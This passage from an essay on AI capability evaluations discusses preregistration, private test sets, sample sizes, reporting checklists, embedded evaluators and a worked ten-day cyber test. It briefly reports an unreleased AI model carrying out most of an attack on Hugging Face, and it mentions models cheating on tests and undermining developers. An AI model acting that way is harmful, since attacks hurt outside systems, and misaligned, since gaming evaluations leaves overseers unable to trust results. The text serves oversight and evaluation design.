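Some staff doubt that slowing down will be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Mills does not establish what share of staff hold these views, and worried people may be more likely to talk to a reporter.

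OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because a model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

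## What would keep capability evaluations from repeating these failures?

OpenAI used its pauses to secure its own systems, but a pause improves an evaluation only if evaluators spend the time on better tests. Medicine and other sciences already have most of the safeguards evaluators would need, though some are expensive and a company in a hurry could bypass others.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

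A company that sees a worrying score before deciding what counts as dangerous can usually find a reason to dismiss it. Preregistration makes this harder. Before they have any results, evaluators file a dated document that sets out the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring and the result that would count as dangerous. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before testing three models. Its program also checked that each reply came from the registered version of the model, and stopped if one did not.

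Registration offers less protection when the model is already available, because evaluators can privately try 20 prompts and register the one that gives the answer they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on questions with known answers, such as whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Seven set-ups produced a false result on an existing model, but only one of them did so again on the next model.

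Their study was about research that uses language models to measure other things, but the same approach would suit tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators would develop the test on the current model and register it before the next one is available. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried.

Developers have adopted parts of this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. But they found no concrete account of what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusion in any of the three reports they examined.

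A fixed plan can interfere with elicitation, because evaluators need to change the set-up after watching the system fail. They can do this on practice tasks and freeze the set-up before starting the real ones. They should also be free to report dangers they find outside the plan. The main purpose of registering the plan is to stop a company from raising the threshold after its system has crossed it.

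### Private test items

Developers cannot train a system on test questions they have not seen, so Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to hold some back. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has published only 12 of the 338 very hard mathematics problems in its FrontierMath benchmark.

FrontierMath was private, but Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Outside mathematicians might have caught some of these errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems.

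A private test can also leak while evaluators are using it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that sending test questions through a developer's servers may expose them, and that a trusted body testing everyone's models would become a bottleneck. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a problem of "mutual privacy", since evaluators need to protect their tests and developers their models.

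Evaluators could reduce these problems by having a few outside experts check the test items before first use and by retiring each item after a fixed number of evaluations. They could then publish the retired items that contain nothing dangerous, so that anyone could look for mistakes.

### Independent repetition

A second team can catch errors that the first team's set-up hides. In its report on o3, OpenAI said the model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model chooses a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models. An exact repeat of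 OpenAI's evaluation would have had the same weakness.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate what repeating an evaluation adds. Suppose a procedure finds a dangerous ability in 90% of the systems that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. A clean result then divides the odds of danger by nine. If evaluators start with a 20% chance of danger, one clean result lowers it to 2.7%, and a second from another team lowers it to 0.3%. The second reduction depends on the two teams making their mistakes independently. If they share a broken grader or poor tools, the chance may stay close to 2.7%.

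Government bodies have begun to repeat tests jointly, as the British, European and Australian teams did with Cybench. For companies, each extra testing team takes more staff time and adds another risk of a leak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outsiders bring independence and specialised expertise, but sees their work as a complement to internal testing.

### Stated uncertainty and minimum sample sizes

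About 300 trials without harm can rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence, but ruling out lower rates takes far more. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a common safety test with 520 prompts. If evaluators want to know whether a system's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23%.

Even 100,000 clean trials could not halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one if that rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

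More trials also don't help if a test cannot distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both, its failure on a new system gives no information about which kind the system is. Evaluators who report only how often their attacks succeed therefore leave out the most important information, which is whether that rate differs between safe and unsafe systems.

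Companies differ even in whether they report basic statistics. Of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues compared, only the one on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test. A compulsory minimum number of trials would be easy to abuse, because a team could reach 300 by repeating one exercise. A useful rule would have to specify the number of different tasks as well as the number of trials.

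### Structured reporting

STREAM is the closest counterpart in AI safety to the medical reporting checklists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Its 28 criteria apply to chemistry and biology tests that use question sets. Under these criteria, a report should describe the threat, how the evaluators built and graded the test, the exact model version, how they elicited the model's capabilities, the number of runs, the uncertainty and how human experts performed. It should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, so that readers can see whether the evaluation was rushed.

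Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Eight of the 23 criteria were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part by any report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and describing the elicitation in full.

The omissions could change how a reader understood the results. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

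The three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit cannot show whether companies have adopted it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, which suggests that the average report was worse. They also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently.

Companies can object that a full description of elicitation would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. Like TRIPOD+AI, STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a poor test.

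### A standing public review

The *BMJ* reviewers kept updating a public record of which COVID-19 models deserved trust. Dangerous-capability evaluations have no equivalent record. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes continuous monitoring of public evaluation reports, which could provide the information for one. But this monitoring would cover only what developers disclose, and someone would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

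Reed and colleagues' procedure would be reasonable to copy. Two analysts independently assessed most of the evaluations, all three researchers settled disagreements together, and each company's safety team could comment before the researchers finalised the ratings. A standing review could do the same for every major release, using a tool similar to PROBAST but with questions about contamination, graders, elicitation and sample size.

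Such a review would often come too late to affect a release, and it could assess only what companies publish. The *BMJ* review is a discouraging precedent, because most new COVID-19 models were still poor almost a year after it first appeared. But hundreds of teams built those models, and many had no reason to expect a second assessment. A handful of AI developers release new systems several times a year, so a bad rating for one report could push its developer to improve the next.

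Independent reviewers would be harder to find than in medicine, because many of the people qualified to judge these tests also design them or work with the companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It would get some of this work, but it is right about the timing because the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

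OpenAI's agreement with Apollo shows what such access can involve. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

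More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and protection from retaliation. No payment should depend on the findings, and evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. They cite the AEF-1 standard, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted early, as an example of such terms. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

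Access by itself may achieve little. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's arrangement for outside evaluators will create meaningful oversight. The main objection is in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The COVID-19 models support this objection, because many of the teams that built them had complete access to their own hospital's records but still analysed too few patients and dropped those with missing data. Evaluators with inside access to an AI company can make similar mistakes.

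Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators use their access to test specific safety claims, such as the claim that training did not reward a model for undermining its developers. It acknowledges that this may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The Belfer study's count of public responses suggests that findings often have little influence.

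Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists outside the companies can form their own view and "evaluate the evaluators". An overly friendly evaluator would then be easier to spot. Publication would also let companies copy each other's successful safety methods, which they struggle to share privately for social and legal reasons. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack included a section on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Company secrets will limit what anyone can publish, but if reports contain only conclusions, the public will have to trust the evaluator as well as the developer.

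### A compulsory wait

Outside evaluators lack the time for rigorous tests, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. A minimum testing period would give them that time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

If Amodei means calendar days, that is about 43 to 64 business days, enough for 14 to 21 rounds of elicitation at three business days each. Some outside teams have had only a week, enough for one round. A fixed wait would also give the company less reason to rush the evaluators, since it could no longer gain a head start by doing so.

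But a wait does not guarantee a good test. A company could leave the model idle for most of the 60 days and run the same weak question set at the end. Deciding which models are "much stronger" would also require a test, and a company might want its model to score low on it to avoid the wait. A model can also do damage during testing, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so the wait would require strong containment. Finally, a company that waits may fall behind one that does not, which is the usual argument for applying such a rule to everyone.

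### What could be ready before the model exists

ISARIC's protocol let British hospitals start collecting data on COVID-19 patients immediately, because the forms and approvals already existed. Evaluators could also prepare much of their work in advance.

Evaluators could build private tasks, have human experts confirm that each one is solvable, and run a do-nothing agent to check that the grader does not reward it. They could also train people to read transcripts and arrange any security clearances. Lawyers for the evaluator and the developer could agree on access, computing power, confidentiality and publication before the results are known, when neither side has a particular finding to protect. A rehearsal on the current model would reveal broken software in time to fix it.

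The plan would also need to specify when testing starts. UK AISI suggests testing a model when it exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer significantly updates it or connects it to new tools, and when outside developments let users draw more capability from it. The last trigger matters because a model that was safe when tested may be able to do more with tools released later.

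Elicitation cannot be finished in advance, because evaluators do not know where a new model will fail. Prepared tasks also go out of date. Tasks that last year's best model could barely attempt may be too easy for the next one, so someone has to keep adding harder ones between releases. Hospitals had a simpler job, since age and oxygen level remained useful predictors as the virus changed.

### What current rules require

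The EU's Code of Practice covers the quality of evaluations in the most detail. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to running scientifically rigorous evaluations whose results others can reproduce, and to eliciting a model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could. The Code's standard of 20 business days for most outside evaluations would be a large improvement on a week.

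California's SB 53 is binding, but it leaves the design of tests to companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which the checking will be weak.

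The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the American standards agency, sensibly asks organisations to document their test sets, their measures and the limits on how far their results generalise, but compliance is voluntary. None of these three documents sets a minimum number of tasks or attempts.

The White House Accord is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have auditors a month before the auditors have a common standard to apply. The standards could also cover how a company supervises its systems but not the quality of its capability tests. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its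 embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the Accord.

### A cyber evaluation in ten days

Suppose a company wants to release a model in two weeks and asks an outside team whether the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. In a hurried evaluation, the team tests the model once on each of 40 public hacking exercises, with open internet access, and then 30 times on one long scenario. The model solves 31 exercises and fails every attempt at the scenario. The company announces that its model cannot carry out a complete attack.

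The test does not support that announcement. The model may have found some of the 31 solutions online, and nobody decided beforehand what number would be worrying. The thirty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 9.5%, and they all come from one scenario and one untuned set of tools.

A better version of the evaluation fits into the same ten business days if the team prepares beforehand. It replaces the public exercises with ten private scenarios, each imitating a defended network, plus two more for practice. Before the ten days begin, human experts have completed all twelve scenarios, and the team has registered its rules, signed the contract and rehearsed on the company's previous model.

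| Business day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the model version and the removal of safeguards; run a do-nothing agent and the previous model to check the set-up |
| 2 to 7 | Two rounds of elicitation on the practice scenarios, then freeze the tools and prompts |
| 8 | 30 attempts at each of the ten scenarios, all in parallel, on an isolated network |
| 9 | AI reviewers read every transcript, and people check all successes and a sample of failures; a second team makes 30 attempts with its own tools |
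| 10 | Apply the registered rules and write the report |

The rules cover three outcomes. If the model completes any scenario in either team's attempts without cheating, the company treats it as having the ability. If cheating or software faults spoil more than 5% of the attempts, the test is inconclusive, and the company keeps the precautions it would use for a dangerous model. The third outcome is that the model fails every attempt and few are spoiled.

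In that case, the main team can report that one agent, working alone with the tools described, completed no attack in 300 valid attempts. It can also report with 95% confidence that the model's average success rate across these ten scenarios is below 1%. If a few attempts are spoiled, the team repeats them.

The average could still hide a weakness in one scenario. If the model had no chance in the other nine, its success rate there could be as high as 9.5%. The 300 attempts are also weaker evidence about other networks than their number suggests, because the team tested only ten networks. Even if those ten were a random sample of well-defended networks, and 30 attempts were always enough to reveal a network the model could break into, up to 26% of well-defended networks could be vulnerable. Reducing that figure would require more scenarios, not more attempts at the same ten.

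The test did not include groups of agents that share discoveries, and it had two rounds of elicitation, far fewer than a determined state could run. Another ten business days would allow about three more rounds.

A clean result would therefore justify a release with safeguards, monitoring and a set date for the next test, but it would not justify removing the safeguards. If the procedure had the error rates in Kaur's example and the company initially put the chance of danger at 20%, a clean result would lower that chance to 2.7%. A company that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a needless precaution would want the chance below 1% before removing the safeguards.

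The schedule has no slack. If the grader breaks on day 8, the team will probably have no valid result by day 10, and the company will have to choose between delaying the release and treating the model as dangerous.
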